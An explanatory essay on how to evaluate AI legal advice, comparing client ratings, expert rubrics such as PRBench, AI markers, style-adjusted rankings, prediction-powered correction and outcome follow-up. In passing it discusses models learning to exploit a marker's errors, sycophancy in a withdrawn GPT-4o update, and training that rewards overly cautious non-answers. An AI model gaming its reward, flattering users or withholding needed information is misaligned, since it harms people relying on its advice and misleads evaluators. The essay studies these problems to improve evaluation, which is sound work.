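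These figures are not error rates, because the professors did not grade correctness. A flag could mean that an answer was wrong or merely confusing, and an error that none of the judges recognised would not be flagged. But the judges knew the subject well, so the study is good evidence that people who prefer AI answers aren't necessarily misled by a lack of expertise.

The study by Salinas and colleagues is weaker evidence that AI gives better legal advice than lawyers. The researchers asked the professors to be concise, spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and avoid research. A lawyer with a client's papers can take longer and look things up. The questions were also self-contained, so nobody had to find missing facts. But the study probably understates what current models can do, since it tested systems from August 2025. When the researchers used another AI model as the judge,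 newer systems also beat the professors, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first.

The professors may have responded partly to style. Longer answers and harder-to-read answers won more often, and lay readers had also preferred ChatGPT's harder prose. Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the text, including length, structure and confidence, and found that AI won more often than these features predicted, so some of its advantage probably came from content. However, counts of words and phrases can't fully measure how fluent or well organised an argument is.

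Other evidence suggests that lawyers respond to presentation. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students assessed versions of a document acknowledging a debt and generally preferred the wordier one. They also consistently rated documents labelled as human-made higher for correctness than those labelled as AI-generated. Nobody in the law professors' study saw a label, which removed that source of bias but not the effect of length.

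Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors shared a professional standard, because two judges who saw the same pair of answers agreed more often than their common preference for AI required. Agreement averaged about 77% on policy questions and 65–68% on the other types. But this argument uses the lowest agreement mathematically possible as its baseline, rather than the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each independently picked the AI answer 75% of the time would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). By this rough standard, the professors agreed clearly more often than chance only on policy questions.

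### Marking against written criteria

When an expert only picks the better answer, the choice doesn't show whether the other answer lost because of a legal error or a clumsy sentence. A rubric makes the reasons explicit, because experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to law and finance.

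The legal section has 500 questions, with a median of 17 criteria each. Lawyers wrote the questions and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to +10, with negative weights for things an answer should not do. Each criterion covers one point and is either met or not. A second expert reviewed the criteria, and an independent expert later judged 93.9% of them valid. An AI model marks answers against the criteria.

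A rubric for the tenant's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that a written reply is due within two weeks | +10 |
| Explains what the reply should contain | +6 |
| Explains the court papers in plain words | +4 |
| Says that nothing needs doing before the hearing | −10 |

The score is usually the points earned divided by the total of the positive weights, here 20. The adviser in the advice office earns 4 points for explaining the papers clearly but loses 10 for having said that nothing needed doing, which leaves −6 points, or −30%. Unlike the factual tests described earlier, this rubric penalises an omission, but only if its author thought of the missing point.

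But the weights can hide a serious failure. An answer that does everything well except mention the deadline earns 10 points, or 50%, the same as an answer that states only the deadline. A tenant who relied on the first answer could lose the defence, while the second at least tells the tenant to act. Akyürek and colleagues reserve weights of 8 to 10 for points without which an answer is inadequate, but an answer can still make up for missing one by meeting several others. Legal aid reviewers avoid this problem by not using a formula, although they rely more on personal judgement.

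### How well the markers agree

To test the marking, two experts and several AI models marked the same answers to 101 questions. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, reports on its *PRBench Legal* page that the experts agreed with each other on 79.6% of marks, and that the chosen AI marker, o4-mini, agreed with them on 80.2%. The kappas were 0.59 and 0.60. Both are much higher than the estimate for the Scottish files, probably in part because it is easier to judge whether an answer mentions a deadline than whether a whole case deserves to pass. The experts still disagreed on about one criterion in five, even though the criteria were meant to be objective.

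On HealthBench, the AI grader also agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

Little of this disagreement comes from some doctors being consistently stricter than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the identity of the doctor accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and the criterion for 15.8%. Agreeing on a pass mark, which helped in Scotland, would therefore change little here. The remaining 81.8% includes both doctors' different opinions of the same answer and real differences between answers, which the analysis did not separate.

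An AI marker with expert-level agreement can be good enough to compare two models over hundreds of questions, as long as its errors don't favour one of them. A marker used for training has to meet a higher standard, because the model can learn to produce answers that the marker wrongly scores highly.

Cost is the main reason to accept this risk. Sherr and Paterson already considered peer review expensive. At ten minutes each, an expert would need nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, to check 100,000 AI answers. With a rubric, experts write the criteria once, and an AI model can then mark any number of answers to the same question.

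### Current scores

When PRBench appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 50% on the full legal set. By December 2026, Scale AI's page listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 61%. But newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored 43%, below the 49% of the much older GPT-5. It may give less complete legal advice, or write more selective answers that meet fewer criteria. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. For the same reason, a developer who trained a model to raise its score might get better advice or just longer lists.

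Models do much better when legal questions have fixed answers. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a set of legal reasoning tasks, the best model answered 88.6% correctly in October. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that a high score on narrow questions doesn't guarantee complete advice. Newer benchmarks such as *LexRubric* (2026) also use rubrics for open-ended legal tasks.

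On HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench for clinical work, the best system scored 59.0 and doctors' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The doctors had unlimited time and internet access, so haste doesn't explain their score, though it might in the law professors' study. Doctors also wrote the criteria, so either practising doctors often leave out things their colleagues consider important, or the criteria require more than a good doctor would choose to write. An answer that makes one urgent point may serve a client better than one that covers everything.

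### Missing records and missing facts

A file shows what the lawyer wrote down, which may not be what the client heard. If the tenant's adviser had noted only "explained papers and next steps", a reviewer would have no record of the wrong advice. The court papers in the file might still show the deadline, and the lack of a reply would then look suspicious. Conversely, a lawyer who gave good advice but kept poor notes can get a low mark. The Legal Aid Agency expects providers to record their advice and confirm it in a permanent form, partly so that another caseworker could take over. In Scotland, advocates kept too few written records for a file review, so the planners agreed to rely mainly on watching them in court.

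An AI conversation gives the reviewer a complete record of the advice, but only the facts the user mentioned. A tenant might not say when legal papers arrived, perhaps because they don't realise that the date matters. A reviewer who reads only the conversation then can't tell whether the deadline has passed, though they can notice that the AI never asked for the date.

PRBench only partly tests for this. About 47% of its legal questions are written from a non-expert's point of view, but experts wrote all of them. A lawyer writing as a tenant will tend to include the legally relevant facts, which a real tenant may leave out.

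Experts may also misjudge what a client can use. Legal aid reviewers treat advice as inadequate if the client couldn't have understood it, but they judge this from the file, without asking the client. Someone who has practised housing law for years may no longer notice which words confuse a first-time tenant.

### Whose standard it is

Practising lawyers have an interest in how strictly their profession is judged. The legal aid scheme bars reviewers from assessing a former employer or a firm they have recently opposed in a case, but these rules against personal conflicts don't remove the profession's common interest in an achievable pass mark. Scottish solicitors accepted peer review of civil legal aid in return for higher fees, and a committee of their professional body ran it, with some members from the Legal Aid Board and the public. Sherr and Paterson argue that a higher pass mark could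 drive out competent firms and leave some areas without legal aid lawyers, which is a good reason for a modest one but also a convenient one for lawyers.

Self-interest doesn't always decide how experts rate work. The solicitors who reviewed files in the contracting pilot gave higher marks to nonlawyers than to other solicitors, and the law professors preferred AI's work to their colleagues'. In the experiment with labelled documents, lawyers may have marked down AI work to protect their profession, or because they knew that AI sometimes invents law. Hiding the source prevents either reason from affecting the comparison.

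AI companies also have an interest in the results of expert review. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) points out that OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tested its own models on it. The doctors who wrote the criteria may have judged independently, but OpenAI chose the questions, the marker and the scoring rule. To test whether its models keep their lead, doctors with no connection to the company could write new criteria for the same questions before seeing any answers.

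## Combining client ratings, expert review and outcomes

Expert review is too expensive for every answer, and client ratings miss too many legal errors to be used alone. Asking clients and experts only about what each can assess makes more sense than averaging their ratings, because a client's opinion of the law is weak evidence whatever weight it gets. A Scottish law school tested this approach in an exam used to decide who may become a solicitor.

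### Clients who grade law students

Students at the Glasgow Graduate School of Law had to pass a filmed interview with a client played by another student. Tutors, who were experienced lawyers, marked the recordings. *Valuing What Clients Think* (Barton, Cunningham and colleagues, 2006) tested whether trained laypeople could do the marking instead.

Their first trial, in 2005, used the student clients. After each of 234 interviews, the client filled in a 13-question satisfaction form, and a tutor who watched the recording filled in a matching form. The two sets of answers were essentially uncorrelated. Either the tutors were poor judges of how clients had experienced the interview, or the student clients were poor raters, or both.

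For the second trial, the researchers recruited nine people from a group of mostly retired volunteers and trained them to play a client from a script and to mark consistently. When the nine first watched a weak interview that staff had scored 15 out of 40, their scores averaged 22. By the last practice interview, their average matched the staff's score of 30.

The researchers also replaced the satisfaction form with an assessment in three parts.

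| Part | What it covered | Who could mark it | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Eight questions, such as whether the student listened, summarised the problem accurately and spoke clearly | Client or tutor | 80 |
| B | Whether the student asked for seven particular pieces of information | Client or tutor | 14 |
| C | The student's written note of the interview | Tutor only | 6 |

Part B used both lawyers' and clients' knowledge. Lawyers decided which seven facts a competent interviewer would ask for, and the client only had to report whether the student had asked for them.

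Barton and colleagues removed the questions asking clients to grade legal advice, because laypeople would need a briefing from a legal expert to judge it. They told students to concentrate on gathering information and let them put any advice in the note for the tutor. The trial therefore can't show whether trained clients would notice wrong advice.

In January 2006, 265 students interviewed the trained clients about wills and estates. The possible grades were merit, competent and not yet competent. On parts A and B combined, client and tutor gave the same grade in 179 of 254 interviews (70%). But most students were competent, so two markers would often have agreed by chance.

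| | Same grade | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Part A (eight questions) | 66% | 0.16 |
| Part B (checklist) | 64% | 0.40 |
| A and B combined | 70% | 0.24 |
| A and B combined, pass or fail only | 85% | 0.34 |

The kappas, calculated here from the published grades, show much better agreement on the checklist than on the questions about listening and clarity. This would be expected if people agree more easily about whether something happened than about how well it was done. The kappa for passing or failing is higher than the rough estimate of 0.17 for two lawyers reviewing the same Scottish legal aid file, but the clients still passed half of the 28 students the tutors would have failed.

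Some of the disagreement was probably the tutors' fault. Tutors failed 18 students on the three parts combined, but staff who re-marked those interviews passed eight of them. In another interview, the client failed a student on part A but the tutor gave a merit. Six of the seven other trained clients who watched the recording also failed it. The tutor watched it again and called it "one of the best interviews I've seen", but the other tutors gave it a bare pass on average.

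The school adopted client marking from the 2006–7 academic year, with staff re-marking every interview that a client failed. This protects students from unfair fails but does not catch undeserved passes. A developer checking legal advice from AI would instead need to have the answers that clients passed re-marked, because a wrong answer that passes does more harm than a good one that fails.

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) now divides the marking in a similar way in the exam for new solicitors in England and Wales. According to the SRA's *What is the SQE?*, the assessor who plays the client marks the interview on skills only. The candidate then writes a note with a legal analysis, which a solicitor marks on both skills and law. The criteria in *Assessments in SQE2* include applying the law correctly and comprehensively.

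Users of an AI adviser could fill in a checklist like part B. If a housing lawyer has put the question on the list, a tenant can report whether the AI asked for the date on their court papers, even though the tenant can't judge whether its answer about them is right.

### A weighted sum or a minimum standard

Somebody has to combine the clients' scores with the experts' scores. The last column of this table does this by giving the client's score 70% of the weight. The scores are invented.

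| Answer | Client | Expert | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm and wrong | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| B: correct and curt | 5 | 9 | 6.2 |
| C: correct and clear | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |

The wrong answer beats the curt one. If w is the client's weight, A beats B whenever

9w + 2(1 − w) > 5w + 9(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 7/11, or about 64%. C has the highest score here, so the weighted sum does no harm if the model writes an answer like C. (A would beat C only if the client's weight were above 75%.) The danger is in questions where the model produces only answers like A and B, because training would then reinforce A.

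If every answer must instead meet a minimum standard, such as a score of at least 6 from the expert, A is excluded however much the client likes it. C then ranks above B because the client rated it higher. This makes good use of the client's ratings, since clients can tell which of two sound answers was easier to understand.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the same choice for balancing helpfulness against safety, and warns that a weighted sum can let helpfulness outweigh safety. It also describes a compromise, which is to subtract a penalty for any shortfall below the standard. With the scores above, the reward would be

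client − λ × max(0, 6 − expert)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Answer A falls 4 points short. With λ = 1 its reward is 5, level with B, and with λ = 2 it is only 1. Unlike outright rejection, the penalty gives a bad answer some credit for getting closer to the standard.

That credit may help a model learn. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes training specialist models on different rewards, then using them to teach another model. In a pilot, specialists trained on scores for their reasoning made stronger teachers than one trained only on whether its answer was correct. The paper suggests the scores gave more detailed feedback.

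The same paper also uses a strict version of the minimum standard, with the reward

correct × (w₁ + w₂ × reasoning + w₃ × conciseness) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A wrong answer gets nothing, however concise it is. *ReCal* (2026) applies a similar rule in a system that sends each question to one of several models. Secondary rewards, such as those for efficiency, count only once the answer is correct enough. It measures correctness by overlap with a known answer, which a computer can calculate. For most legal questions there is no such answer on file, so a lawyer or an AI marker would have to supply the expert score.

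Minimum standards have drawbacks. In the invented example, raising the standard from 6 to 9 would remove C and leave the curt answer, so clients would lose a clear explanation to gain one point in the expert mark. Marking errors also matter more for answers near the minimum. If experts' marks vary around an answer's true quality with a standard deviation of one point, an answer that deserves a 7 will fall below 6 about 16% of the time, and one that deserves a 5 will pass as often.

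A strict standard can also reward excessive caution. "See a housing lawyer immediately" contains no legal error, so it passes if the expert score only penalises mistakes, and the model may learn that saying very little is the safest way to pass. But a tenant who can't get an appointment within two weeks would still miss the deadline. The standard has to require the important information as well as forbid errors. If no answer meets it, the model should say what it is unsure of and where to get help soon, rather than give the failing answer users like best.

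As Sherr and Paterson warned about legal aid lawyers, a standard set too high could leave some people with no advice at all.

### Separate reward models

Applying a minimum standard during training requires a competence score for every answer the model writes. A reward model fitted to overall preferences can't provide one, because it gives a single number that mixes competence with everything else raters like.

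Some reward models give more than one score. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model that gives an overall score and separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training both kinds of score on the same internal representation let the attribute scores perform competitively with limited data. An earlier method, ODIN, trains one reward for quality and another for length, so developers can use the quality reward alone.

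The 2025 paper's experiments, however, used another model trained on human preferences as the reference standard. The tests could therefore show that answers pleased people more, but not that the answers were more accurate.

Separate outputs also won't help if the same lay raters supply all the labels. Clients who like an adviser tend to rate everything about the adviser highly, so a tenant's separate marks for accuracy and friendliness may both reflect how much the tenant likes the adviser. The labels for legal competence have to come from people who know the law.

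In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues trained one reward model on users' hearts and two others, for helpfulness and safety, on expert annotators' choices. But each reward model had its own set of prompts, so an answer to a prompt in the hearts set could earn a reward for its predicted hearts without the helpfulness model scoring it. This setup did not impose a minimum standard, which would require the same answer to satisfy both the hearts model and the helpfulness model.

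Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the heart model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. The researchers tried filtering these cases out of its training data, which had little effect, and then relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Both versions trained on hearts still scored lower on safety than the version trained without them. No version had a minimum standard, so the trial can't show whether one would have prevented this.

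Han and colleagues also propose using the heart model to decide whether to release a new model. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They would use it alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mainly captures a positive tone. If failing any one check blocked a release, the checks would set a minimum standard for the model as a whole. OpenAI had no such rule for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update it soon withdrew.

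### Adjusting votes for length and format

Arena uses a cheaper method, which needs no experts. It estimates how much length and formatting affect users' votes and removes that effect from its ranking. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how this "style control" works. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength and predicts votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. Style control adds a term for the difference in style:

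log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The style features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, and each has its own coefficient γ. The method divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens produce a much larger value when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

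For example, a model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival leads by 0.41 in log-odds. If its answers are always longer, and the extra length adds 0.35 to that lead, the gap in strength is only about 0.06. The two models would be almost level if their answers were equally long.

When Arena first tried this adjustment in 2024, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also controls for loading time, which removes one part of service quality from the comparison.

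The right adjustment for style may depend on the subject. In August 2025 Arena stopped using style control by default for answers based on web searches, because style affected those votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena has had a separate ranking for legal and government questions since November 2025, and an adjustment estimated from all topics could be too large or too small for those questions.

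Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether such adjustments make a ranking measure ability better. In the French votes, controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, including one that fell 48. But comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured ability better than the original. They recommend publishing both rankings so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on presentation.

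One likely reason is that the adjustment also removes credit when extra length makes an answer more complete. Li and colleagues acknowledged that longer answers may really be better, and planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

Style control also can't supply knowledge that voters lack. It can reduce b, the weight on manner, but does not raise a, the weight on competence.

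### Correcting ratings with an expert sample

Experts can supply the missing knowledge without checking everything. Suppose users call 80% of a model's 10,000 answers helpful. Lawyers check a separate random sample of 400 rated answers and find 61% correct, while users approved 82% of the same 400. In the sample, approval overstated correctness by 21 points. Applying that correction to the full set gives

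80 + (61 − 82) = 59%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a few careful measurements with many easily obtained predictions from a computer model. They trace the formula for averages to survey sampling. User ratings can take the place of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate is right on average even when the easily obtained measure is biased.

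How precise it is depends on how well the cheap measure follows the careful one. With n answers checked by experts and N others rated only by users, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (approval − correctness) / n + variance of approval / N)

The totals in the example don't say which answers users approved, so the margin could fall anywhere between two extremes.

| Estimate of the share of correct answers | Result | Margin of error |
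|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' 400 verdicts alone | 61% | ±4.8 points |
| Corrected, if approval is unrelated to correctness | 59% | ±6.1 points |
| Corrected, if users approved every correct answer | 59% | ±4.1 points |

If approval is unrelated to correctness, adding 10,000 user ratings makes the estimate worse than using the lawyers' verdicts alone. Even in the best case, those ratings improve the estimate only as much as about 150 more expert reviews would. A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) avoids the worst case by giving user ratings less weight when they predict the lawyers' verdicts badly, but no version of the method can extract information about correctness that the ratings don't contain.

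The more accurate the cheap measure is, the less expert review is needed. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, showing that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms took 449 human-labelled images without a computer model's predictions and 189 with them. For legal advice, an AI marker using a lawyer's rubric would probably be a better cheap measure than user approval.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, reports a commercial trial that used an AI judge to rank three versions of a search system. The AI judge's ratings alone could not separate the versions, because they were too high for all three by similar amounts. Combining 8,400 of its judgments with 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, produced a clear ranking. A live test with customers confirmed the order, and the best version raised daily sales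 by about 4%. This is good evidence that correcting an AI judge with a small set of human labels can work in practice, but experts need much longer to judge a piece of legal advice than a search result.

Correction can also protect good advice from a judge's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether plainer writing improves an AI's feedback. The AI judge favours long answers, and plain writing makes them shorter, so the judge's scores show no measurable benefit. The benefit appears only after the student corrects the scores with human labels. The same bias could lead a developer to abandon plain-language legal advice.

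The method requires the experts' sample to be random and to come from the same population as the large set. If the lawyers reviewed only answers that users had complained about, their findings would not apply to the rest. If only one user in a thousand rates an answer, an estimate from rated answers may not hold for unrated ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the sample when the mix of questions changes in a known way, but this assumes that answers to the same kind of question are as likely to be correct as before. Experts also disagree with one another, and the corrected figure can be no more accurate than their judgments.

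A corrected average also doesn't show which answers are wrong, so a developer who knows that about 41% are incorrect still couldn't use the figure to reward one answer over another. It is better suited to comparing models or checking one before release. Each new model needs a new sample, since training on approval can widen the gap between approval and correctness. Checking 400 answers at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours of work, which a large company could easily pay for.

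A random sample of 400 may also be too small to judge the advice given to a particular group. If one question in ten came from someone with a hopeless claim, the sample would include about 40 such questions, and the margin of error for the answers to them would be about 15 points. Lawyers could check a larger share of these answers and give each one less weight in the overall average.

### Following up what happened

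Experts can agree on advice that fails in practice, for example because no tenant manages to follow it. Detecting such failures requires asking clients later what happened.

The closest measure of an outcome in the AI trials is whether users come back. Han and colleagues found that people whose first-day feedback had a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still using Meta's chatbot 8 to 14 days after first using it. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and more thumbs-down went with lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. Hearts may therefore reflect more than a momentary reaction, but returning to a chatbot is a poor measure of legal advice. A tenant who got the right answer may have no reason to come back, and people in the experiments on personal conflicts were more willing to return to an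 AI that took their side.

Real legal outcomes are harder to use. A hearing may be months away, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Cases also differ in strength, so a simple comparison of outcomes can make the worse adviser look better. In this invented example, two AI advisers each help 100 tenants facing eviction.

| Tenants who kept their homes | Strong defence | Weak defence | All |
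|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser X | 60 of 80 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64% |
| Adviser Y | 17 of 20 (85%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 41% |

Adviser Y does better with both kinds of tenant but looks much worse overall, because most of its users had weak defences. Rosenthal dealt with this by having a panel value each injury claim without knowing the result. AI developers have the easier option of assigning users to models at random, as Meta did in its test of hearts. With enough users, each model then gets a similar mix of cases.

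Even with random assignment, a trial needs many cases to distinguish a real difference between models from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of tenants who keep their homes, it would need about 1,560 results for each model. If only 28% of people replied to the follow-up, as in the English postal survey of legal aid clients, it would have to contact about 5,600 people for each model. Tenants who had lost their homes might also be the hardest to reach. In that case, if one model's users lost their homes more often, more of its failures would be missing from the data, and the trial would underestimate the difference.

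Measuring an earlier and more direct result would help. Two weeks after the conversation, the developer could ask the tenant, "Did you send the court a written reply?" The tenant can answer this reliably, and the answer depends less on the judge or the strength of the case than the final result does. Sending a reply is still only a step towards a good outcome, since the reply can be late or badly argued. A lawyer would have to choose the question, because otherwise the developer might ask only whether the tenant felt ready for the hearing.

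None of the trials described here followed people after they received legal advice to see the result, or compared a weighted sum with a minimum standard on legal questions. A first trial could randomly assign users to models trained in these two ways, have lawyers check a random sample of answers from each, and later ask users whether they had taken the necessary step.
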